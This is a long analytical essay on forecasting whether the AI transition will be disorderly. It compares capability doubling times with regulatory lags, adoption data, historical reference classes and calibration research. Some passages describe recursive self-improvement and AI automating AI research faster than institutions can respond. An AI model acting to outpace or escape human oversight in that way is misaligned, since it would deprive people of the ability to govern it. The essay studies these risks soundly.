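A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, the horizon for real work would trail the benchmark's by about a year and a half but double at the same rate. Naam finds that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but if he is right, the doubling time for real work is longer than METR's figure, and forecasters who use that figure will overestimate the pace that institutions have to match.

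### Adoption: who uses it

Adoption is much further behind. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily.

The Census Bureau measures the share of firms that use AI, so a florist who writes captions with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has rebuilt its call centre around one. Gallup measures the share of workers who use AI, including those whose employers haven't adopted it.

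Daily use is probably the best of these measures for a forecast about jobs, since a chatbot that someone consults every few months is unlikely to be replacing them. Gallup measured daily use at 10% in the third quarter of 2025, and it grew by a factor of 1.6 to 16% in a year. At that rate it doubles about every 18 months, which is four or five times as long as METR's doubling time. The comparison is limited because a share can't exceed 100%, so daily use can double only 2.6 more times from 16%.

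### Response: when the rules arrive

A response lag starts when a capability appears. That date is often hard to establish, so people tend to measure the lag from the day someone proposed a law in response.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

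California and New York passed shorter laws more quickly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December.

| Law or provision | Proposed | Takes effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 |
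| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses, original date | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses, proposed later date | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

By this count, California regulated general-purpose models about four times as fast as the EU. The order reverses if we count from the release of a new capability, such as GPT-4 in March 2023. The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied about 29 months after that release, California's SB 53 about 34 months after, and the RAISE Act will take effect about 46 months after. The EU already had a bill under way when GPT-4 came out, and added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

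California's 12-month figure also excludes SB 1047, a stricter bill from February 2024 that Newsom vetoed. The lag is 23 months if counted from that first attempt. A forecaster can get almost any ranking of governments by choosing the start date, so she should choose it before looking at the results.

### How many doublings fit inside a lag

With a response lag and a doubling time, the comparison takes one division:

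doublings during a lag = response lag ÷ doubling time

During an institutional lag, the capability grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings in that period. The EU AI Act, for example, had a lag of roughly 40 months from proposal to entry into force.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 40 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.7 | about 50-fold |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 6.2 | about 70-fold |
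| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 9.3 | about 600-fold |
| 4 months | 10 | about 1,000-fold |
| 3.6 months (latest, in Faisal) | 11.1 | about 2,200-fold |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 13.7 | about 13,000-fold |

If the starting point is tasks that take a person a working week, 50-fold growth would reach tasks that take about a year, and 1,000-fold growth would reach tasks that take about 20 years. It would not be practical to time people on tasks that long.

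The multiples in the last column are very sensitive to the doubling time, which is in the exponent. METR describes 196 days as seven months, and that rounding alone changes 70-fold to 50-fold. The confidence interval on the 131-day figure corresponds to multiples from about 190-fold to 2,700-fold. Quoting the number of doublings is safer than quoting the multiple, which sounds more precise and more frightening than the data justify.

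Shortening the lag greatly reduces the growth that occurs during it. At four months per doubling, SB 53's 12 months contain three doublings, or eightfold growth, and the RAISE Act's 22 months contain 5.5, or about 45-fold growth. The lag for the EU's rules on high-risk uses would contain nearly 20 doublings with the proposed later date.

### From doublings to harm

None of this measures disorder. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the gap as AI's capabilities minus society's capacity to control them, but explain that it can't be calculated because neither quantity has an agreed scale. A widening gap needn't mean that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have been more than sufficient to begin with, and a constant gap may have been unsafe all along.

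Harm also depends on what people do with a system. A fairly weak model with access to a payment network could do more damage than a stronger one without it.

The legal side of the ratio is just as imprecise. A statute can be in force without being effective. The Commission could fine the makers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, a year after their duties began. A statute can also remain effective through many doublings, because it applies to each new model from a large developer without amendment. The ratio also favors less ambitious laws, which is partly why California, with SB 53, looks better than the EU.

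*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early framework for the part that the ratio leaves out. It traces harm through a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. The paper defines "adaptation" as reducing the damage while taking the development and spread of the capability as given.

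One example from Bernardi and colleagues is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which trick particular employees into giving away access. A company could make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its staff's contact details private, which they call avoidance. It could make success less likely by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files, which is defence. It could also plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief's customers can't rely on what they buy, which is remedy because it limits the damage after the break-in.

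Society manages all this through a repeating cycle of identifying and assessing risks, working out responses, and putting them into effect. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to adapt in this way "resilience". One could measure the speed of adaptation by timing a full cycle for a particular harm, though the framework itself includes no speeds. These times will vary enormously. A firm can buy a phishing filter in a week, or about a twentieth of a doubling time.

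Most of the laws in the table wouldn't count as adaptation in this sense, because they regulate what developers build and release. The EU's bans on particular uses come closer to counting. So a forecaster who measures only how long laws take to pass will miss some of the fastest responses, as well as slow ones such as rewriting a school curriculum.

### The case that the gap will widen

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human deliberation and political procedure would not speed up to match. If events had moved ten times faster, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

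Their argument depends on AI speeding up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong that feedback would have to be. The paper's basic model has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find better ones, usually making it harder because researchers find the easy improvements first. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find the next improvement.

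Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the results. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without any extra researchers or computing power. Suppose the first loop contributes 0.4, and a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable. The second loop then has to contribute more than 0.6 for progress to accelerate, so a 1% gain in capability would have to speed up algorithmic progress by more than 1.2%.

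They put real data into the model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability. For self-sustaining acceleration, research productivity would need to rise by at least 15% for each point on the index. Since coding agents arrived, it has risen by about 9% per point. That was still below the threshold in September 2026, but the figure has been increasing.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate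 properly.

Lifland and colleagues now all think AI will probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would rather keep the AI systems that do its research than a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the same evidence as a strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards. Progress roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power for experiments. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still slow progress later.

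The difference matters a lot for the lag formula, which assumes a constant doubling time. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. All future doublings would then take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so infinitely many would fit inside the lag, although computing power or electricity would run short long before that. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the one before, only about seven would fit. Whether the doubling time is shrinking therefore matters more than its exact value today.

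Even a self-sustaining loop might not disrupt much outside AI labs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could run on narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, without similar gains in the broad abilities the rest of the economy needs. They also expect that political and regulatory limits could slow deployment substantially.

### The case that people and organisations set the pace

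Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor begin from those limits in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they class as "normal" technologies even though both transformed societies. They argue that in many consequential fields, use trails invention by decades, largely for safety reasons. A hospital, for example, can't tell from a benchmark score whether a diagnostic system will miss its sickest patients.

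If they are right, the doubling time to divide by is that of AI use, not METR's, because institutions mostly have to cope with the effects of AI, which appear as people use it. Dividing the 40-month lag by the 18-month doubling time for daily use at work gives just over two doublings, or nearly fivefold growth. That is a large change for a labour ministry to handle, but far smaller than a thousandfold increase.

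In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than capabilities will. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

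Kapoor and colleagues describe the period as turbulent. They think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. In the clinical trials example, they ask whether drug testing can be made faster.

The argument that slow adoption gives governments time is much stronger for some kinds of disorder than for others. Mass unemployment requires thousands of firms to adopt AI and reorganise around it, whereas a single group with one capable model could attack a payment system. Of the six signs of disorder suggested earlier for the United States, a jump in unemployment or a collapse in payroll taxes should be less likely if adoption is slow, but slow adoption offers little protection against an AI-driven event that kills 50 people.

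### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

People had to redesign factories to make use of electricity, but an AI agent can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records, drafting the training materials and filling in the compliance forms. That would make earlier technologies a poor guide to how fast AI spreads.

How much time AI saves depends on how much of the delay consists of work it can speed up. Suppose an organisation needs 60 months to adopt AI fully, and 24 of them are taken up by work that AI can do ten times as fast. Those 24 months shrink to 2.4, and the total falls to about 38. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the other 36 months, which are needed for safety trials, talks with unions, waiting for contracts to come up for renewal, and managers' decisions. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

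The surveys don't yet show AI adoption keeping pace with capability. They are weak evidence against this reply, though, because agents that can do a day's work or more are so new. Epoch AI's test is some evidence for the reply. Epoch studies AI and presumably has few objections to using it, but the models weren't good enough for its work. Where capability is the obstacle, better models could remove it quickly.

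Faster adoption would make disorder more likely unless institutions also responded faster. AI can help a legislature's staff draft a bill or summarise 10,000 public comments, but Amdahl's law applies here too: the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the total time saved. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after Hochul signed it, and very little of that year is spent on drafting. Legislators often include such a delay to give companies time to comply.

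### Could a crisis speed up institutions?

Governments can act fast in an emergency. Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, and Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days later. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. Each response took less than a sixth of a four-month doubling time. A forecaster who assumes that every response takes 40 months is therefore wrong about emergencies.

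However, emergency spending is easier than introducing new rules, because treasuries and central banks already know how to do it. New rules took far longer after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks didn't have to comply with most of the Volcker rule, which restricts their speculative trading, until July 2015, almost seven years after Lehman failed. A response to AI that needed new technical standards, or inspectors with skills that governments don't have, would probably be closer in speed to the Volcker rule than to the bank rescue.

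The crisis also has to come before the response. If a payment system fails for three days and Congress responds well two weeks later, the disruption has still happened. Quick action would lower the probability of disorder under a definition that requires lasting damage, such as a year of high unemployment, but would make almost no difference under one that counts a 48-hour outage.

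## Testing whether the argument supports a number near 100%

If AI is advancing much faster than institutions can respond, a disorderly transition is more likely, but the forecaster still needs a reference class to start from.

### Five earlier transitions

She should choose her test before she looks at the cases. For example, she could ask whether the technology was a main cause of an uprising or civil war that killed at least 1,000 people within 50 years of the technology's first practical use. The table gives the answers for five technologies and shows what changes if the window is 100 years.

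| Technology | First practical use | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | About 1450 | No | Yes (German Peasants' War, 1524–25) |
| Industrialisation | 1776, Watt's steam engine | No | Yes (June Days in Paris, 1848) |
| Electricity | 1882, Edison's power station in New York | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | No | No, so far |
| The internet | 1991, the World Wide Web | Yes (Arab Spring, from 2010) | Yes |

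One of the five transitions was disorderly within 50 years, so Laplace's rule gives a 29% chance that the next one will be too. Within 100 years, three of the five were disorderly, which raises the chance to 57%.

Several of these verdicts are easy to dispute. Unemployment and food prices may have mattered more than Facebook in the Arab Spring, and without Facebook the 50-year figure falls to 14%. The test also excludes wars between states. If it included them, nuclear weapons would pass in their first year, because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

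The choice of technologies is a bigger problem, because the first to come to mind tend to be those that caused the most upheaval. Adding the telegraph, the telephone, refrigeration, antibiotics and the shipping container, none of which set off a civil war, cuts the 50-year figure to 17% and the 100-year figure to 33%. Selection can also hide disorder, because a catastrophe might leave few historians to record it. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, could have ended in nuclear war.

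### Did the printing press cause a civil war?

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist Samuel Hammond relies heavily on a comparison with the printing press. His "null hypothesis" is that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising as the press was. In the first essay, he connects printing to the English Civil War. Printed output was growing rapidly, Parliament's control over publishing all but collapsed in 1643, and religious radicals could find one another and organise against the Church.

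The mechanism is plausible, but the war began in 1642, almost two centuries after Gutenberg. England's previous great civil war, the Wars of the Roses, started in 1455, before the country had a printing press. If a country has a civil war every couple of centuries, one will eventually follow any invention. The Peasants' War in the table has a similar weakness, since English peasants revolted on a large scale in 1381 without printed pamphlets.

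Hammond widens the reference class in *Ninety-five theses on AI*, where he writes that the agricultural revolution, printing and industrialisation all featured regime changes "to varying degrees". That phrase could cover both the beheading of Charles I and a gradual extension of the vote. He thinks an intelligence explosion is "likely" to bring state collapse or regime change, which is well short of almost certain. In the second essay of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he does call it certain that the US government of 2040 will look as different to people today as the government of the 1940s would have looked to pre-industrial people, but a government could change that much in an orderly way.

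*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) treats much of the same history as a series of shocks that new institutions eventually absorbed. For instance, societies took decades to learn to govern printing, and ordinary life has continued under nuclear deterrence and treaties. But Makrehchi's list of shocks that left governance intact includes the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population. If societies can absorb a shock like that, they can go through almost any amount of disorder while absorbing one. Makrehchi also says that short-run shocks are inevitable.

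So two centuries could pass without disproving either Hammond's prediction of war or Makrehchi's prediction of recovery. Makrehchi does propose one test with a time limit. If labour markets, education and law adapt to AI within years, AI resembles earlier technologies. If AI overwhelms them within months, it is probably a break with the past.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the debate over whether AGI will transform society is largely a subjective disagreement about how technological change works, rather than about the technology. If so, two well-informed people could keep different reference classes indefinitely, even with more historical evidence. A forecaster who starts from 57% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 14 to reach 95%, and one who starts from 29% needs a ratio of nearly 48.

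### Steps that must all happen

She can split the forecast into steps to see where that evidence might come from. A disorderly transition by 2040 requires that advanced AI arrives, people use it widely enough to matter, institutions respond too late, and the damage passes some threshold. The probability of such a transition is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, as long as each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

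Even if every step is "very probable", the forecast can fall well short of certainty. Four steps at 95% each give only 81%. For the whole forecast to reach 95%, the steps would have to average nearly 99%.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used the same method to conclude that transformative AI was almost certain *not* to arrive by 2043. It was an entry in an essay contest whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted AI as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to be under $25 an hour, and was in use at scale. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, so the scepticism didn't come from dislike of the field.

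| Step, assuming the earlier ones | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 95% |
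| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The 2043 result amounts to 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI won't exist by then, or odds of about 250 to 1.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying ten probabilities below 100% nearly always gives a small number. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, although 80% might feel generous for each step. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the danger with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%.

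By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so the later stages should have had higher probabilities from the beginning. That adjustment is hard to make when the earlier victories are still hypothetical.

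Arbital gives other reasons why the product may be too low. A listed stage may turn out to be unnecessary, as Silver's last one did. People tend to choose middling probabilities, and a sceptic can always think of another stage.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid because the formula is a theorem. The mistakes are in what people put into it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed the Silver case and replied that their steps were generic enough to cover many kinds of AI and that their probabilities were conditional. For example, their 46% for chips and power assumed a world already building factories far faster than today, and they would have given a much lower figure without that assumption. They also ran the calculation for 2100 to show that the method could produce a high probability.

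The 2100 calculation shows that multiplying ten steps doesn't always give a tiny result. But it doesn't show that the 2043 inputs are right, and those inputs matter a great deal if the steps share a cause. Better algorithms, for instance, make AI cheaper to run and also attract investment in chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recommend that anyone who thinks some steps rise and fall together should keep the least likely of them and set the rest to 100%. If the first five steps are a single trend, that leaves 16% for the technology and 38% for avoiding the derailments, or 6% in total, which is 15 times their answer.

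Critics also noticed that the list includes five kinds of outside event that could delay AI and none that could speed it up. If a government crash programme, an unexpected algorithm and an investment boom each had a 1% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043 on its own, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 3.3%. One author accepted that counting such events is reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

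### How the ten steps look now

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited the slow progress of self-driving cars to support their doubts about algorithms, and wrote that AI drivers matching humans in quality and cost were not assured even by 2043. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities. Recent models running on existing chips can finish software tasks that take a person about a week. This counts especially against the cost step, because its 16% estimate came from comparing the computing power AI might need with that of a human brain, and from expecting hardware to improve only about a hundredfold in 15 years.

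The second step is less settled. The models fell short in Epoch AI's test, and people still learn unfamiliar jobs in ways that models don't. Progress in software also helps less with robots and power stations.

Suppose a reader now gives 90% to each of the first two steps and 80% to the third, and leaves the rest unchanged. The total rises to about 7%, which is 17 times the original estimate but still means 93% confidence that transformative AGI won't exist by 2043. Most of that confidence comes from the steps about robots, chips, regulation and war. The original estimate looks much too low in hindsight, mainly because three doubtful steps became much more likely together, but it hasn't been proved wrong, since 2043 is still 16 years away.

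### One route is enough

A forecaster of disorder may be tempted to list many things that might go wrong and point out that only one of them has to. This can lead her to overestimate the total probability, an error that TFD, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a reverse multiple-stage fallacy in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. If the routes can't happen together, their probabilities add up, and so do small overestimates. Eight such routes at 12% each give 96%, but if each should have been 9%, the total is 72%. Adding a ninth route at 12% would bring the first total to 108%, which is impossible and should make her suspect her estimates.

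TFD notes that people rarely do this sum openly. They say that "the case for X is disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit. Such a case is easy to build from, for example, Forethought's list of "grand challenges" that rapid AI progress could bring in quick succession, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to seize resources in space. Anyone who thinks an orderly transition requires governments to handle every item on a list like that will conclude that it is hopeless.

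But "governments handle every challenge" is itself a chain of steps, so a forecaster can repeat Silver's mistake. Suppose there are eight challenges and governments have a 70% chance of handling each. If the challenges are independent, the chance of handling all eight is 6%, which makes disorder 94% likely. Suppose instead that a government that has handled the first challenge has an 80% chance of handling the second, and one that has handled both has a 90% chance with each of the rest. The chance of handling all eight rises to 30%, and the chance of disorder falls to 70%. A near-certain forecast can therefore depend on assuming that governments don't learn from earlier challenges and that their successes aren't evidence of competence.

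Counting scenarios is also an unreliable way to set a starting probability. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which suggests a starting probability of 9%. They concede that someone who listed 20 futures with it and two without would start at 91%. Counting can inflate the probability of disorder in the same way, because it is easier to write vivid descriptions of things going wrong than of things working normally, such as a benefits office processing claims on time.

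A forecaster can check an estimate near 100% by also arguing for the opposite conclusion. Joseph Carlsmith did something similar in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which multiplied the probabilities of six premises to reach about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. One reader objected that this meant being 95% confident that there would be no such catastrophe, which seemed very high. Carlsmith answered that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires. He added an appendix with fewer premises and a version that argued for the opposite conclusion, and he gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. That range is nearly useless for betting, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 5% alone. A forecaster of disorder could estimate the chance of an *orderly* transition from scratch and see whether the two estimates add up to 100%.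 If she gets 95% for disorder and 20% for order, at least one of the arguments is wrong.

### When the argument itself might be wrong

Even a careful forecaster can have a mistaken argument without knowing it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for reports that put the risk of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. The overall probability is

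P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | unsound) × P(unsound)

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

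The same formula pulls very high estimates down. Suppose an argument from AI's speed gives a 99% chance of disorder, the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and disorder would still be 60% likely if it weren't:

0.99 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.951, or 95.1%

The chance of an orderly transition has risen from 1% to 4.9%, and four of those 4.9 points come from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If a sound argument gave a 100% chance of a disorderly transition instead of 99%, the overall chance would rise only from 95.1% to 96%. To reach 99% overall, the forecaster would also have to get the chance of a flaw down to 2.5% or less.

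A 10% chance of a flaw is consistent with a method suggested by Ord and colleagues, which multiplies the probabilities that an argument's theory is adequate, its model is adequate and its calculation is correct. For the speed argument, the theory is that institutions which fall behind cause serious disruption. The model uses the number of METR doublings in a response lag as a measure of pressure on society. The calculation is one division. If the theory and model each have a 95% chance of being adequate, and the arithmetic has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 90% chance of being sound.

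Ord and colleagues collected historical error rates that make even the arithmetic look less reliable. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws, and audits found errors in around 88% of spreadsheets in real use. Many of those errors probably didn't change the conclusion. But the theory and model behind a forecast of social disorder are far less tested than those behind an asteroid's orbit, so the error rate should be higher than in physics.

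### Caution or an excuse?

Under this formula, a hidden flaw in an argument matters only if the event would be much less likely without that argument. The United States will almost certainly hold a presidential election in November 2028, and that would still be almost certain if one argument for it turned out to be bad, so the adjustment is close to zero. It would be a misuse of the formula to avoid ever being confident about anything because every argument might have a hidden flaw.

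So the probability of disorder if the argument is flawed needs as much thought as the chance of a flaw, and shouldn't automatically be 50%. A forecaster might base it on history. The 60% in the example is close to the 57% from the 100-year window, but using the 50-year figure of 29% lowers the overall answer to 92%. A forecaster who has other strong reasons to expect disorder could use 90%, which gives an overall answer of 98.1%.

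Independent arguments also reduce the doubt. If two separate arguments each gave 99% and each had a 10% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only 1% of the time. If one sound argument is enough to support 99%, the total would be 98.6%. The arguments must be separate, because two essays that extrapolate METR's chart share its flaws, and two histories that start from printing share the flaws of that starting point.

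If the forecaster already lowered her estimate from 99.9% to 99% because METR's tasks might not represent ordinary work, lowering it again for that reason would count the same doubt twice. She can still lower it further for flaws she hasn't thought of, because an argument can't fully account for the chance that it is wrong.

A sceptic has to make the same adjustment. Suppose the 0.4% estimate has a 10% chance of resting on a flawed argument, and that transformative AGI by 2043 would be 20% likely in that case, which is within the contest judges' range. The estimate then rises to 2.4%, about six times the original. Someone who applies the formula to forecasts of disorder but not to forecasts of calm is using it as an excuse. So is someone who says "I might be wrong" without being able to name a flaw or point to similar arguments that failed.

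### How the forecast could fail

Specific doubts are the most useful, so a forecaster who puts the probability of a disorderly transition at 95% should look for ways it could turn out orderly. For the estimate to hold, their combined probability can't exceed 5%.

AI progress could slow down for technical reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or electricity, which would give institutions more time. If the forecasting question is void when advanced AI never arrives, a delay would count only if advanced AI still arrived eventually. Some delays would also be disorderly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave war a 30% chance of derailing transformative AGI, partly because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could shut down most of the world's AI chip production.

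An effective pause would require governments or developers to stop frontier work long enough for institutions to catch up, and both have strong incentives not to. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that AI may soon be able to develop its own successor, which would "utterly transform the economy", but also calls building the technology one of the best ways for humanity to advance. If people who expect such large upheaval still want to build, a voluntary pause probably needs a frightening incident first, and that incident might already count as disorder.

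Regulation could arrive early enough to work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to react forcefully once people felt their jobs were unsafe, and gave regulation a 30% chance of delaying transformative AGI past 2043. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast that institutions will almost certainly be too late. Hammond's answer, which he discusses in an interview with Forethought, is that AI could overwhelm courts and regulators with volume, much as hackers crash a website by flooding it with traffic. Even a law passed in time wouldn't help much if the agency enforcing it received a million AI-written complaints a week.

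Finally, adoption could be slow enough for institutions to keep up. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that steam engines made coal cheaper to mine, which made steam power cheaper, but British economic growth per person never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread. One of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's examples supports both sides. The business case for video calls was much the same in 2019 as in 2023, but companies ignored it until the pandemic, when they switched within weeks. Slow adoption of AI could end just as abruptly, and a government relying on it would have little warning.

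The table puts hypothetical numbers on the four routes, assuming that they don't overlap.

| Route | Chance it happens | Chance of an orderly transition if it does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical slowdown | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Effective pause | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Early regulation that works | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Slow adoption | 20% | 30% | 6% |

Together, these routes to order give an orderly transition an 18% chance, so disorder can be at most 82% likely. Adding up routes to order can produce the same overestimate as adding up routes to disorder, so a sceptical forecaster might halve every contribution. Her estimate of disorder would then rise only to 91%. To defend 95%, she would have to cut the total for order by almost three-quarters and explain which routes she rules out.

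## Checking calibration near certainty

A forecaster can have good reasons for a 95% estimate and still be right much less than 95% of the time when she feels that sure. In most of the studies psychologists have done on this since the 1970s, people who said they were almost certain were wrong several times as often as they expected, though people in a few professions did much better.

### How often people are right when they are almost sure

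Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran the classic experiments in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). In one, 66 people were shown 106 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. For each pair, they picked the more common cause in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. Their accuracy matched the odds up to about 3 to 1, then rose only slowly. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At a million to one, they were right about 90% of the time.

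The overconfidence persisted in another group even after the researchers gave them a lecture on how odds relate to probabilities. The researchers also asked 42 people whether they would bet money on answers they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better. Thirty-nine agreed, and as a group they would have lost money.

These questions had clear factual answers, so neither vague wording nor an unpredictable future can explain the errors. Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent such errors. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts with deadlines, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire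 by the end of 2022. Statements the officials rated 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time. The bias was similar for facts and forecasts.

Friedman cautions that the surveys measured quick intuitions and that officials would put more effort into a real decision. He also found that the officials were too ready to believe what they read. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a smaller error than at 90%. People can also be too ready to believe that the transition will be disorderly, so a survey should ask half of its respondents how likely it is to be orderly.

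Tetlock's study of political experts is closer to the task of forecasting disorder. It ran for almost 20 years, and the experts typically rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, according to an online summary of his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Most questions had fairly clear answers and resolved within one, three or five years.

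A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, gives the total as 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) gives it as about 28,000, probably because it counts each set of three outcomes as one prediction.

Tetlock's main result, as he gives it in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, is that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. According to the review, about 27% of the events they called sure things didn't happen, and about 15% of those they gave little or no chance did. Experts who said "certain" were therefore right about 73% of the time, hardly more often than those who said 90%. The study used a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, so experts couldn't answer 95% or 99%, and the results don't show whether they could have told those two apart.

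Tetlock found that experts who relied on one big idea, whom he called "hedgehogs", forecast worse than "foxes", who drew on many sources. Hedgehogs also said "certain" or "impossible" far more often. Anyone who derives a 99% chance of disorder entirely from the speed of AI is reasoning like a hedgehog.

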